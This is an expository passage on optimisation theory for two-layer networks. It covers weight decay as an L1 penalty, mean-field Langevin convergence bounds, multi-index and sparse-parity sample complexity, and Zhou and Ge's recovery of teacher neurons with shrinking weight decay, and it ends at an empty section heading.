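Adding weight decay to the usual loss is a milder change than landscape design, which replaces the loss with one built for the proof. Practitioners often use weight decay anyway. In a very wide network, the resulting objective is convex in the distribution of neurons, though not in the individual weights. Gradient descent can still get stuck, so theorists often add noise as well. Their proofs show that training can succeed with close to the smallest possible number of examples, but many of them allow exponentially many neurons or steps.

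### Weight decay as an L1 penalty

Take one ReLU neuron $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$. For any $c>0$, replacing $a$ by $a/c$ and $w$ by $cw$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, because $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$. The weight decay on the neuron does change:

$$\frac12\Bigl(\frac{a^2}{c^2}+c^2\|w\|^2\Bigr)=|a|\,\|w\|+\frac12\Bigl(\frac{|a|}{c}-c\,\|w\|\Bigr)^2.$$

The last square is zero when $c^2=|a|/\|w\|$, so the smallest penalty for a given output is $|a|\,\|w\|$. If $a=4$ and $\|w\|=1$, the penalty is $(16+1)/2=8.5$. Rescaling with $c=2$ gives $a=2$ and $\|w\|=2$, and the penalty falls to 4.

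At a minimum of the regularised loss every neuron is balanced in this way, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty for free. Weight decay on both layers therefore has the same minima, up to rescaling, as the objective

$$L+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|\,\|w_i\|.$$

This is an L1 penalty, a sum of absolute values, on the sizes of the neurons' contributions. Statisticians use L1 penalties to find solutions with few nonzero terms. Weight decay on the output weights alone instead favours spreading a function over many features. For example, splitting a neuron with $a=1$ into 100 copies with $a=0.01$ reduces the sum of squared output weights from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the L1 penalty unchanged. Two neurons that point in the same direction with opposite signs increase the L1 penalty even though their outputs cancel.

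Gradient flow balances the layers without any explicit rescaling. The loss itself changes $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ at equal rates, so with weight decay of strength $\lambda$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(a^2-\|w\|^2\bigr)=-2\lambda\bigl(a^2-\|w\|^2\bigr).$$

The imbalance in the example starts at 15. With $\lambda=0.001$, it takes 500 units of time to shrink by a factor of $e$, and without weight decay it never shrinks. Zhou and Ge avoid this delay by using the L1 form directly in their middle stage and then rescaling the neurons. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies how neurons gather into a few groups, in three stages, under plain weight decay on all parameters. It considers networks with one-dimensional inputs and large initial weights.

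### Why the regularised network needs fewer examples

In the distribution behind the gap that Wei and colleagues proved between a regularised network and its kernel, $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. The other two and the label take four equally likely combinations:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | $+1$ |
| $-1$ | $0$ | $+1$ |
| $0$ | $1$ | $-1$ |
| $0$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

No linear function of the input correlates with the label, but four ReLU neurons compute it exactly:

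$$y=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(-x_1)-\sigma(x_2)-\sigma(-x_2).$$

The loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, a standard choice for two classes. It is small when $yf(x)$ is large and positive. The normalised margin $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $y_if(x_i)$ on the training set after scaling the weights to norm one. If the weights have norm $R$ before scaling, the loss is roughly $e^{-R^2\gamma}$, so among networks of equal norm, the one with the largest margin has by far the smallest loss. Wei and colleagues proved that, as the strength of weight decay goes to zero, the normalised margin at the global minimum approaches the largest possible for the architecture. Their proof also covers deeper ReLU networks.

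In the four-neuron solution, the squared weights add up to 8 and $yf(x)=1$ on every example, so the margin $\gamma$ is $1/8$ in every dimension. A standard bound on the test error after training on $n$ examples is proportional to the length of the inputs divided by $\gamma\sqrt n$. The inputs here have length $\sqrt{d-1}$, so the error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and it is small when $n$ is a large multiple of $d$.

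The neural tangent kernel treats all input directions alike because the random initial weights have no preferred direction. A simplified calculation shows where $d^2$ comes from. Linear terms are useless here, so consider the predictor $\sum_i y_i(x_i\cdot x)^2$. The random coordinates add a sum $N$ of $d-2$ signs to each inner product. The informative coordinates raise the average of $(x_i\cdot x)^2$ by 1 if $x_i$ and $x$ have the same label, and by 0 otherwise. About half of the examples share the label of $x$, so the total signal is about $n/2$. But $N^2$ varies by about $\sqrt2\,d$ between examples, so the total noise is about $\sqrt{2n}\,d$. The signal exceeds the noise only when $n$ is above $8d^2$, or 80,000 examples for $d=100$. The theorem of Wei and colleagues shows that the error stays above a constant with up to $d^2$ examples for every choice of coefficients in the kernel predictor,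 not only the labels $y_i$.

Their simulations used weight decay of ordinary strength. A teacher network with 10 neurons labelled 200 examples with 20 inputs each, and the student network started from large random weights. The student fitted the training set within 50 steps, with or without weight decay. By step 20,000, the network with weight decay had moved further from its initial weights and reached higher test accuracy. Without weight decay, few neurons switched on or off on the training examples, so training stayed in the kernel regime.

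### Convexity over distributions of neurons

The sample count above applies to the global minimum, and a separate argument has to show that training gets there. Mean-field analysis provides one by describing a very wide network through the distribution $\mu$ of its neurons:

$$f_\mu(x)=\int\Psi(x;\theta)\,d\mu(\theta),\qquad \Psi(x;\theta)=a\,\sigma(w\cdot x),\quad\theta=(a,w).$$

The output and the weight decay $\lambda\int\|\theta\|^2d\mu$ are both linear in $\mu$. A convex loss applied to a linear function is convex, so the objective is convex in $\mu$. The two solutions for the target $|x_1|$ have weights that average to zero, but they differ only in the order of their neurons, so they are represented by the same distribution $\mu$.

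Gradient descent cannot take full advantage of this convexity because it moves each neuron continuously, whereas the straight path between two distributions may require neurons to vanish in one place and appear in another. If no neurons are near a useful direction, training can stall.

Wei and colleagues fix this by continually replacing a small fraction $r$ of the neurons with random ones:

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(\mu v)-r\mu+rU,$$

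where $v$ is the velocity that gradient descent gives to each neuron and $U$ is the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. Whenever $\mu$ is not optimal, convexity implies that either the ordinary flow lowers the objective quickly or there is a direction in which extra neurons would lower it. A few fresh neurons always point in nearly that direction. Their two layers reinforce each other, so they grow exponentially until they affect the output. The objective comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum in time $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithms and factors polynomial in the number of examples and the initial gap. A version with discrete steps needs polynomially many of them.

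However, the replacement rate $r$ is exponentially small in $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring a further polynomial factor in the exponent, $r$ is about $10^{-100}$. A finite network would have to be impossibly wide to replace even one neuron at that rate. The theorem therefore gives a polynomial bound on training time for infinitely wide networks, but no polynomial bound on width. It also assumes a differentiable activation, which rules out the ReLU. The theorem uses ordinary weight decay, but standard training does not continually replace neurons.

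### Noise as an entropy penalty

Mean-field Langevin dynamics fills empty regions by adding random noise to every gradient step. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, analyse a network that averages $m$ neurons $\Psi(x;w_j)$, with the update

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j-m\eta\,\nabla_{w_j}J+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_j.$$

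Here $\xi_j$ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and $1/\beta$ is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. The factor $m$ offsets the $1/m$ in the average. The objective is

$$J(\mu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\bigl(f_\mu(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\frac\lambda2\int\|w\|^2\,d\mu(w).$$

Let $J'[\mu](w)$ be the rate at which $J$ changes when one adds neurons at $w$. In the limit of many neurons and small steps, their distribution obeys

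$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\mu\nabla J'[\mu]\bigr)+\frac1\beta\Delta\mu=\nabla\cdot\Bigl(\mu\,\nabla\bigl(J'[\mu]+\tfrac1\beta\log\mu\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The diffusion term $\Delta\mu$ comes from the noise, and the second equality holds because $\Delta\mu=\nabla\cdot(\mu\nabla\log\mu)$. Noisy gradient descent on $J$ is thus noiseless gradient descent, over distributions, on

$$F(\mu)=J(\mu)+\frac1\beta\int\mu\log\mu.$$

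The last integral is the negative entropy of $\mu$, which is small when the neurons are spread out. It is strictly convex, so $F$ has a unique minimum $\mu_*$.

The convergence rate follows from three facts. Let $\nu$ be the distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta J'[\mu]}$, where the neurons would settle if $J'[\mu]$ stayed fixed. Write $H=\int\mu\log(\mu/\nu)$ for the relative entropy between $\mu$ and $\nu$, and $I=\int\mu\,\|\nabla\log(\mu/\nu)\|^2$. Then

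$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-\frac{I}{\beta^2},\qquad F(\mu)-F(\mu_*)\le\frac H\beta,\qquad H\le\frac C2\,I.$$

The first is the usual formula for the decrease along a gradient flow, and the second follows from the convexity of $J$. The third is the log-Sobolev inequality, an assumption about $\nu$ in which $C$ is the log-Sobolev constant. Together they give

$$F(\mu_t)-F(\mu_*)\le e^{-2t/(\beta C)}\bigl(F(\mu_0)-F(\mu_*)\bigr).$$

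The weight decay in $J$ keeps the neurons from drifting to infinity under the noise. The penalty no longer reduces to the L1 form, because here the output weights are fixed and the activation is bounded.

Practitioners do not normally add Langevin noise, which has the same strength in every direction throughout training. The noise in SGD cannot replace it. SGD noise comes from the choice of examples, so it vanishes when the network fits every example exactly and the weight decay is zero. In a two-layer network, it also moves a neuron only along combinations of the inputs in the batch. The entropy penalty therefore counts as non-standard regularisation.

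### Why convergence can take exponential time

If the data had no effect on $J'$, only the weight decay would remain, and $\nu$ would be a Gaussian with $C=1/(\beta\lambda)$. The data term changes the logarithm of $\nu$ by a bounded amount proportional to $\beta$, and a bounded change multiplies $C$ by at most an exponential of its size. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues obtain

$$C\le\frac{1}{\beta\lambda}\,e^{4\beta BS},$$

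where $B$ bounds the activation and $S$ bounds the slope of the loss. The time for the gap to shrink by a factor of $e$ is $\beta C/2$, hence at most $e^{4\beta BS}/(2\lambda)$. With $B=S=1$ this is $27/\lambda$ for $\beta=1$ and about $10^{17}/\lambda$ for $\beta=10$. The exponential reflects a real difficulty as well as a crude bound. A neuron in a poor valley of $J'$ can leave only through a run of lucky noise, which becomes exponentially less likely as the temperature falls.

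Raising the temperature would not help, because the entropy penalty would then keep the neurons from learning features. Suppose the neurons lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and must gather within distance 0.1 of one direction. This lowers their entropy by about $d\log10$ compared with a uniform spread, or 230 for $d=100$. To keep the penalty below 1, $\beta$ must then exceed 230, and the bound on the time grows exponentially with $d$.

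*Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) proves a faster rate near the minimum, based on the Poincaré constant of the stationary distribution instead of its log-Sobolev constant. At low temperature the rate typically improves by a factor of about $\beta$, which is small compared with an exponential. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves convergence for Langevin training of finite-width networks, but only for the training loss.

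Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also found a setting in which polynomial time is enough. If the weight vectors stay on a sphere, its curvature helps the noise mix the neurons, and $C$ remains bounded as long as $\beta$ is below a constant times $d$. With this much noise, the loss can be low only if the target can be built from neurons spread widely over the sphere, which excludes any target that depends on a fixed number of directions.

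### Targets with a few hidden directions

A multi-index target depends on the input only through a few unknown directions, so it is a natural test of feature learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved a guarantee for almost any such target. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) studied teachers with $M$ neurons and students with weight vectors on the sphere in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used weight decay without added noise in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. The table gives their results for standard Gaussian inputs, leaving out logarithmic factors, where $d^{o(1)}$ is a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $d$.

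| Result | Targets | Neurons | Examples | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | Almost any function of a few directions | Exponential in $d$ | $d$ | Exponentially many steps in $d$ |
| Shang and colleagues | Weighted averages of $M$ neurons | Infinite | $Md/\varepsilon$ for error $\varepsilon$ | Exponential in the number of examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomials that meet a condition on second-order information | $d^{o(1)}$ | $d^{1+o(1)}$ | $d^{o(1)}$ steps |

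The exponential cost in the first row is partly the price of generality. The theorem covers targets with arbitrarily large generative exponent, and for these, known lower bounds imply that a statistical query learner with only about $d$ examples needs exponential computation. The cost is lower if the inputs vary mostly along the relevant directions. For a target with one direction $u$ and inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the effective dimension

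$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{u^\top\Sigma u}$$

replaces $d$ in the sample count and in the exponent. If coordinate $i$ has variance $1/i^2$, a target that depends on the first coordinate has $d_{\text{eff}}$ below 1.65 however large $d$ is. A target that depends on the tenth coordinate has $d_{\text{eff}}$ of about 164, and the exponential becomes prohibitive again.

Shang and colleagues find that at low temperature the neurons gather around the teacher's directions, in proportion to the teacher's output weights, even though the entropy penalty favours a uniform spread. At temperatures well above about 1, they stay spread out. With a single teacher neuron $w_*$, they gather around $w_*$ if the information exponent is odd and around both $w_*$ and $-w_*$ if it is even. The exponent does not affect how the error depends on $d$ or on the number of examples $N$.

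These results describe the end of training. The best error rate requires a temperature of at most about $1/N$, and Shang and colleagues guarantee convergence only after a time exponential in $N$. With 1,000 examples, $e^N$ is about $10^{434}$. Without noise, the global minimum is just as accurate, but nobody has proved that training reaches it. The student must also use the same activation as the teacher. Shang and colleagues give a mismatched example in which the error does not go to zero even with unlimited data.

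Zhang and colleagues avoid exponential time by following the early steps of gradient descent instead of waiting for it to settle. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and each neuron evolves separately. They choose weight decay that cancels the old weights at every step, so each step replaces $w$ by a multiple of

$$\hat\Sigma w,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

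where $\ell_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ when the output is zero. This is power iteration, a standard way to find the leading eigenvectors of a matrix. The expected value of $\hat\Sigma$ has nonzero eigenvalues only along the relevant directions, and the theorem assumes that it has one for each of them. After $T$ steps, sampling noise has shrunk by a factor of $(d/n)^{T/2}$. The weakest relevant direction has also shrunk, by $\kappa^T$ relative to the strongest, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant eigenvalue. Training must stop after the noise has faded but before the weak directions have, which requires about

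$$n\approx\kappa^2d^{1+1/T}+T^2\kappa^{2T}d\log d$$

examples. One step gives the $d^2$ of Damian and colleagues. For $d=10^4$ and $\kappa=2$, and with constants left out, one step requires $4\times10^8$ examples, two steps require $10^7$ and four steps require $4\times10^8$ again. As $d$ grows, the best $T$ grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$.

The factors $d^{o(1)}$ can be enormous at realistic sizes. For a quadratic target with the same $d$ and $\kappa$, the formula for the width gives about $10^{34}$ neurons even under the most favourable assumption about the activation. In an experiment on a quadratic target with $\kappa=2$, Zhang and colleagues used four neurons and trained both layers together from a standard initialisation with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. The number of examples needed was a power of $d$ whose exponent fell towards one as $d$ grew.

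The weight decay in the theorem has the usual form but is stronger than usual. To cancel the old weights, the coefficient must be $1/\eta$, which is 10 for a step size of 0.1. Wei and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 in their simulations with the same step size. The theorem also assumes that the layers are trained separately, on two independent sets of examples.

If a single hidden direction has only $k$ nonzero coordinates, the number of examples needed can depend on $k$ instead of $d$. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs about $k^{s_*}$ examples and two iterations, where $s_*$ is the generative exponent, and proves a matching statistical query lower bound. The algorithm gives all neurons the same update, which is not standard.

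### Sparse parities

A $k$-sparse parity is a parity of only $k$ of the $d$ input bits, and mean-field Langevin training can learn it from about $d$ examples. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that the 2023 proofs of this result require computation exponential in $d$. Noise can also help networks of practical size. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports that a moderate amount of noise lowered the number of examples needed in experiments on sparse parities with noisy gradient descent.

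Small networks without such help appear to need many more examples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that a standard network of bounded width and depth needs about $d^{k-1}$ steps of one-pass SGD for $k\ge2$, or about 10,000 steps for $d=100$ and $k=3$. Theorists have proved the conjecture for some algorithms, such as population gradient descent with added noise. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that SGD can match the statistical query lower bound if it uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

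A wider network can learn from fewer examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proved that a network can learn sparse parities with few examples and many neurons, many examples and few neurons, or intermediate numbers of both. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) works out both extremes for a single gradient computation. One neuron connected equally to all inputs is enough to identify the parity if the gradient is accurate to about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. For $d=100$ and $k=3$, this accuracy is 0.01 and takes on the order of 10,000 examples. At the other extreme, the network contains a block of $k$ neurons for every set of $k-1$ coordinates, or 14,850 neurons for the same $d$ and $k$. The gradient then needs only constant accuracy, and the number of examples grows only like $\log d$. The theorist chooses the hidden weights of these blocks in advance,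 so the network does not have to learn its features.

Ordinary gradient descent from random weights still cannot learn parities over many coordinates. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for a parity over $s$ coordinates, the expected length of the gradient at random weights is at most $e^{-s/9}$ once $s$ exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the network's size. For $s=1000$ this is below $10^{-48}$, far too small to detect with any realistic number of examples.

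## Recovering the teacher's neurons with shrinking weight decay

Zhou and Ge use the exact population gradient and a shrinking weight decay to recover the teacher's individual neurons as well as its output. Gradient descent brings the population loss as close to zero as desired without a wider network. Weight decay matters most late in training, because without it student neurons can cancel each other and stop moving.

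### The teacher and the first two stages

The inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher is a sum of $m_*$ ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length one, plus a linear function and a constant. Its output weights can have either sign. The neurons span only $r$ of the $d$ input dimensions, and any two of them differ by an angle of at least $\Delta$, counting $w$ and $-w$ as the same direction. The last assumption is that the matrix

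$$H=\sum_i a_i^*\,w_i^*(w_i^*)^\top$$

has rank $r$. Up to a constant, $H$ is the average second derivative that Damian and colleagues used in their one-step method. The assumption excludes some simple teachers. If the neurons $e_1$ and $e_2$ have output weight 1 and the neurons $(e_1\pm e_2)/\sqrt2$ have output weight $-1$, then $H=0$ and the theorem does not apply.

Before training, Zhou and Ge subtract the constant and linear parts of the labels. Since $\sigma(z)=z/2+|z|/2$, each teacher neuron then contributes a multiple of

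$$\bar\sigma(z)=\frac{|z|}2-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

which is the same for $w$ and $-w$. The student is an ordinary ReLU network with an extra trainable constant and linear term, so it can make the same correction.

The first stage is Damian and colleagues' single gradient step, which leaves each hidden weight vector almost entirely in the teacher's subspace. Each vector has a probability of at least order $\varepsilon_0^r$ of landing within a small angle $\varepsilon_0$ of a given teacher neuron, so with $(1/\varepsilon_0)^{O(r)}$ student neurons, every teacher neuron has one nearby. If the exponent is exactly $r$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, that is 1,000 student neurons for $r=3$ and $10^{10}$ for $r=10$.

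The second stage keeps the hidden directions fixed and fits the output weights, the constant and the linear term by minimising

$$L+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|\,\|w_i\|,\qquad\lambda=\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}.$$

This is a convex problem. Afterwards the algorithm rescales each neuron so that $|a_i|=\|w_i\|$, and the last stage can use ordinary weight decay. The regularised loss is now within order $\varepsilon_0$ of its minimum, but the student's directions are only roughly right.

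### The loss surface near a solution

The third stage runs gradient descent on both layers from this point. It would be easy to analyse if the loss curved upwards in every direction around each perfect solution. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) examines this condition for orthonormal ReLU teachers, with all output weights fixed at 1 and no regulariser. If student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the loss curves upwards in every direction at a perfect solution, with curvature at least $1/4-1/(2\pi)\approx0.09$. With even one extra student neuron, the loss curves downwards in some direction at points arbitrarily close to the solution. Exponentially fast convergence would still be guaranteed if the squared length of the gradient were at least a constant times the loss, but this weaker condition also fails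 there.

The difficulty comes from student neurons that share a teacher neuron. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, give an example with the activation $|z|$. Two student neurons are tilted away from the teacher neuron $w_*$ by an angle $\delta$ in opposite directions, with lengths chosen so that their combined output equals the teacher's wherever $w_1\cdot x$ and $w_2\cdot x$ have the same sign. The signs differ only for inputs almost perpendicular to $w_*$, which are a fraction of order $\delta$, and the error on those inputs is also of order $\delta$. The squared loss is therefore of order $\delta^3$, or about $4\delta^3/(3\pi)$ by direct integration, whereas a single student neuron tilted by $\delta$ has a loss of about $\delta^2$. For $\delta=0.1$ the losses are 0.0004 and 0.01, so the surface is much flatter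 when the neurons' errors offset each other.

Such directions are uncommon. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir also prove that, around a solution that splits each teacher neuron equally, the loss curves towards the solution in most directions. The exceptions are directions in which the displacements of the neurons sharing a teacher neuron add up to almost zero.

Zhou and colleagues proved that gradient descent still converges without a regulariser if all output weights are positive. They set each output weight equal to $\|w_i\|$ and kept the activation $|z|$. Once the loss is below a threshold that depends only on the teacher,

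$$\|\nabla L\|\ge\kappa L,$$

where $\kappa$ does not depend on the number of student neurons. Under gradient flow the loss falls at rate $\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\kappa^2L^2$, so $L\le1/(\kappa^2t)$. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes time of order $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in a bowl.

With random directions and fitted lengths, getting below the threshold required a number of neurons exponential in $d$. Estimating the teacher's subspace first reduced this to a number exponential in the number of teacher neurons.

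### Neurons that cancel

Positive output weights rule out pairs of student neurons $(a,w)$ and $(-a,w)$, whose outputs cancel on every input. Ordinary networks allow both signs, so they can contain such a pair. If the other neurons match the teacher, the loss and its gradient are zero, and the pair never moves, whatever the direction of $w$. A perfect fit in these networks therefore does not imply that every student neuron matches a teacher neuron.

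Weight decay removes the pair by charging for its weights. The regularised loss is

$$L_\lambda=L+\frac\lambda2\sum_i\bigl(a_i^2+\|w_i\|^2\bigr).$$

If $a=\|w\|=1$, the pair adds $2\lambda$ to the loss without changing the output. When the remaining error is negligible, gradient flow gives $da/dt=-\lambda a$ and $dw/dt=-\lambda w$, so the weights halve every $0.69/\lambda$ units of time, or every 69 units for $\lambda=0.01$.

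Partial cancellation also increases the penalty. A teacher neuron with output weight 1 can be matched by student neurons in the same direction with output weights 3 and $-2$. The L1 form of the penalty is then $5\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, so the loss falls if the neuron with the wrong sign shrinks and the other adjusts to compensate.

Cancellation can also stop training before it reaches a good fit. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, fit a linear target $u\cdot x$ with the network $v_1\sigma(w_1\cdot x)-v_2\sigma(w_2\cdot x)$. The correct solution has $v_1w_1=u$ and $v_2w_2=-u$. But for every $c>0$ the population loss also has a stationary point at

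$$v_1w_1=(c+1)u,\qquad v_2w_2=cu.$$

At these points, the second neuron cancels part of the first and leaves $\sigma(u\cdot x)$, which is correct on only half the inputs. The points form a continuous family, and the loss has no downward curvature at any of them. In a simulation with fixed output weights, gradient descent converged to such a point when the hidden weights started near $1.5u$.

### The dual certificate

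To prove that weight decay forces neurons into the teacher's directions, Zhou and Ge use a dual certificate, a tool from the theory of sparse recovery. This function $\eta$ gives every direction a score from $-1$ to $1$. A teacher neuron's direction scores $1$ if its output weight is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, and every other direction scores strictly between $-1$ and $1$. The sum of the scores of a network's neurons, weighted by their signed sizes, cannot exceed the network's total size, and equals it only if every neuron lies in a teacher direction with the right sign.

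The total score also depends only on the network's output, so a student with nearly the same output as the teacher must have nearly the same score. If the student's total size is no larger than the teacher's, little of that size can be in neurons that point in wrong directions.

Formally, there is a function $p(x)$ such that, for all $w$ of length one,

$$\eta(w)=\mathbb{E}[p(x)\,\bar\sigma(w\cdot x)],\qquad \eta(w_i^*)=\operatorname{sign}(a_i^*),\qquad |\eta(w)|\le1-\rho\,\delta(w)^2,$$

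where $\delta(w)$ is the angle to the nearest teacher neuron and $\rho$ is a positive constant. Assume that the student's layers are balanced and its constant and linear terms fit exactly. Let $b_j=a_j\|w_j\|$ be the signed size of student neuron $j$ and $\delta_j$ its angle to the nearest teacher neuron. Write $N=\sum_j|b_j|$ and $N_*=\sum_i|a_i^*|$ for the total sizes of student and teacher. The teacher's score is $N_*$, and the student's score differs from it by at most $\|p\|\sqrt L$, where $\|p\|^2=\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]$. Therefore

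$$\rho\sum_j|b_j|\,\delta_j^2\le N-N_*+\|p\|\sqrt L.$$

Let $\zeta$ be the optimality gap, the difference between the current regularised loss and the lowest value that a network of any width can reach. The teacher's own regularised loss is $\lambda N_*$, so $L+\lambda N\le\lambda N_*+\zeta$, which gives $N-N_*\le(\zeta-L)/\lambda$. Since $\|p\|\sqrt L-L/\lambda$ is never more than $\lambda\|p\|^2/4$,

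$$\sum_j|b_j|\,\delta_j^2\le\frac1\rho\Bigl(\frac\zeta\lambda+\frac{\lambda\|p\|^2}{4}\Bigr).$$

Zhou and Ge prove the same bound with slightly different constants. If $\zeta$ is of order $\lambda^2$, the right-hand side is of order $\lambda$, so as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the size of any neuron not in a teacher direction must also go to zero.

The remaining step is to construct $\eta$. For a single teacher neuron with output weight 1, one can take $p(x)$ proportional to $\bar\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$. The score is then 0.96 at an angle of 10 degrees from $w_*$, 0.71 at 30 degrees, 0.22 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees, and $\rho=0.4$ works. With several teacher neurons, these broad peaks overlap, and each can shift the score at the other neurons away from its required value. Zhou and Ge make the peaks narrower by using only Hermite components of degree at least about $1/\Delta^2$, up to logarithms.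 A component of degree $k$ falls off as $\cos^k\theta$, which for $k=40$ is 0.005 at an angle of 0.5 radians. The narrow peaks barely overlap, so small corrections are enough to give each teacher neuron exactly the right score. This construction makes $\|p\|$ larger, with polynomial growth in $m_*$ and $1/\Delta$.

### Why the gradient stays large

The certificate bounds the total size of distant neurons, but the proof also needs student neurons close to every teacher neuron. Zhou and Ge show this using a second test function with a single, sharper peak at one teacher neuron. This function guarantees a student neuron within an angle of order $\zeta^{1/3}$ of that teacher neuron, whereas the certificate alone would give $\zeta^{1/4}$. They also prove that the combined weight $\sum_ja_jw_j$ of the student neurons nearest to teacher neuron $i$ is within order $(\zeta/\lambda)^{3/4}$ of $a_i^*w_i^*$.

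These facts give a direction in which the loss must fall. Along it, distant neurons and those with the wrong sign move towards zero, and each nearby neuron $w_j$ moves towards $q_{ij}w_i^*$, where the shares $q_{ij}\ge0$ satisfy $\sum_ja_jq_{ij}=a_i^*$. If the layers are nearly balanced and little cancellation remains, the loss falls along this direction at a rate of at least order $\zeta$. The movement has bounded length, so the gradient has length at least of order $\zeta$.

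If the layers are out of balance, the guarantee is weaker. Enlarging one layer of a neuron and shrinking the other leaves its output unchanged to first order, so only the penalty produces a gradient in that direction, and its length may be as small as order $\zeta^2/\lambda$. Allowing for this case gives

$$\|\nabla L_\lambda\|^2\ge C\,\frac{\zeta^4}{\lambda^2}\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad C_1\lambda^2\le\zeta\le C_2\lambda^{9/5},$$

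for small enough $\lambda$ and constants that depend only on the teacher. The range is narrow. Leaving out the constants, its upper end is only ten times its lower end at $\lambda=10^{-5}$.

### Halving the weight decay

A fixed $\lambda$ would leave a permanent error, because weight decay makes every neuron slightly too small. For one teacher neuron with output weight 1, a student neuron of size $c$ in the same direction has regularised loss

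$$0.091\,(1-c)^2+\lambda c,$$

which is lowest at $c\approx1-5.5\lambda$. The squared loss there is about $2.8\lambda^2$. At $\lambda=0.01$ the neuron is 5.5% too small, and halving $\lambda$ halves the shortfall and divides the squared loss by four.

Zhou and Ge therefore divide the last stage into epochs and halve $\lambda$ after each. An epoch starts with $\zeta$ at most of order $\lambda^{9/5}$ and lasts until $\zeta$ is of order $\lambda^2$. Halving $\lambda$ changes the objective, but the gap to its new minimum is still of order $\lambda^2$. For small enough $\lambda$, this is below the limit on $\zeta$ at the start of the next epoch, so the argument can repeat.

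The gradient bound also bounds the length of an epoch. Under gradient flow $d\zeta/dt\le-C\zeta^4/\lambda^2$, so $\zeta^{-3}$ grows at a rate of at least $3C/\lambda^2$ and reaches $\lambda^{-6}$ within time $1/(3C\lambda^4)$. Each halving of $\lambda$ multiplies this bound by 16, so the last epoch dominates the total. Since the squared loss at the end of an epoch is of order $\lambda^2$, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ epochs and total time of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

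The number of actual gradient steps is much larger, because the proof limits the step size to order $\lambda^{12}/d^3$. The resulting bound is of order $d^3/\varepsilon^8$ steps, which is $10^{22}$ for $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants. The bound is polynomial, but it is little help in estimating how long training takes in practice.

### What the theorem guarantees

Under the assumptions on the teacher, a student with at least $(1/\varepsilon_0)^{O(r)}$ neurons, up to logarithmic and teacher-dependent factors, reaches population loss $\varepsilon$ in polynomially many steps with high probability. The threshold $\varepsilon_0$ depends on the teacher but not on $\varepsilon$, so the same network can reach any accuracy.

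Methods that freeze the first layer after one or a few steps lack this property. They learn the subspace, but the neurons' directions within it remain random, so the output layer must approximate the teacher with random features, which takes $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(r)}$ neurons. If the exponent is $r=3$, lowering the error from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the width from 1,000 to a billion. Zhou and Ge's width would stay at 1,000 if $\varepsilon_0$ were 0.1, because further training corrects the directions.

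The exponential dependence on $r$ comes entirely from the first stage, which must place a student neuron near every teacher neuron by chance. The last stage works with as few as $m_*$ student neurons if the starting gap is small enough. Zhou and Ge only sketch an argument for finite samples, in which the first step needs about $d^2$ examples.

The second stage differs most from standard training. It replaces joint training between the early and final stages, where Zhou and Ge leave convergence as an open problem.

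### Training both layers through the middle

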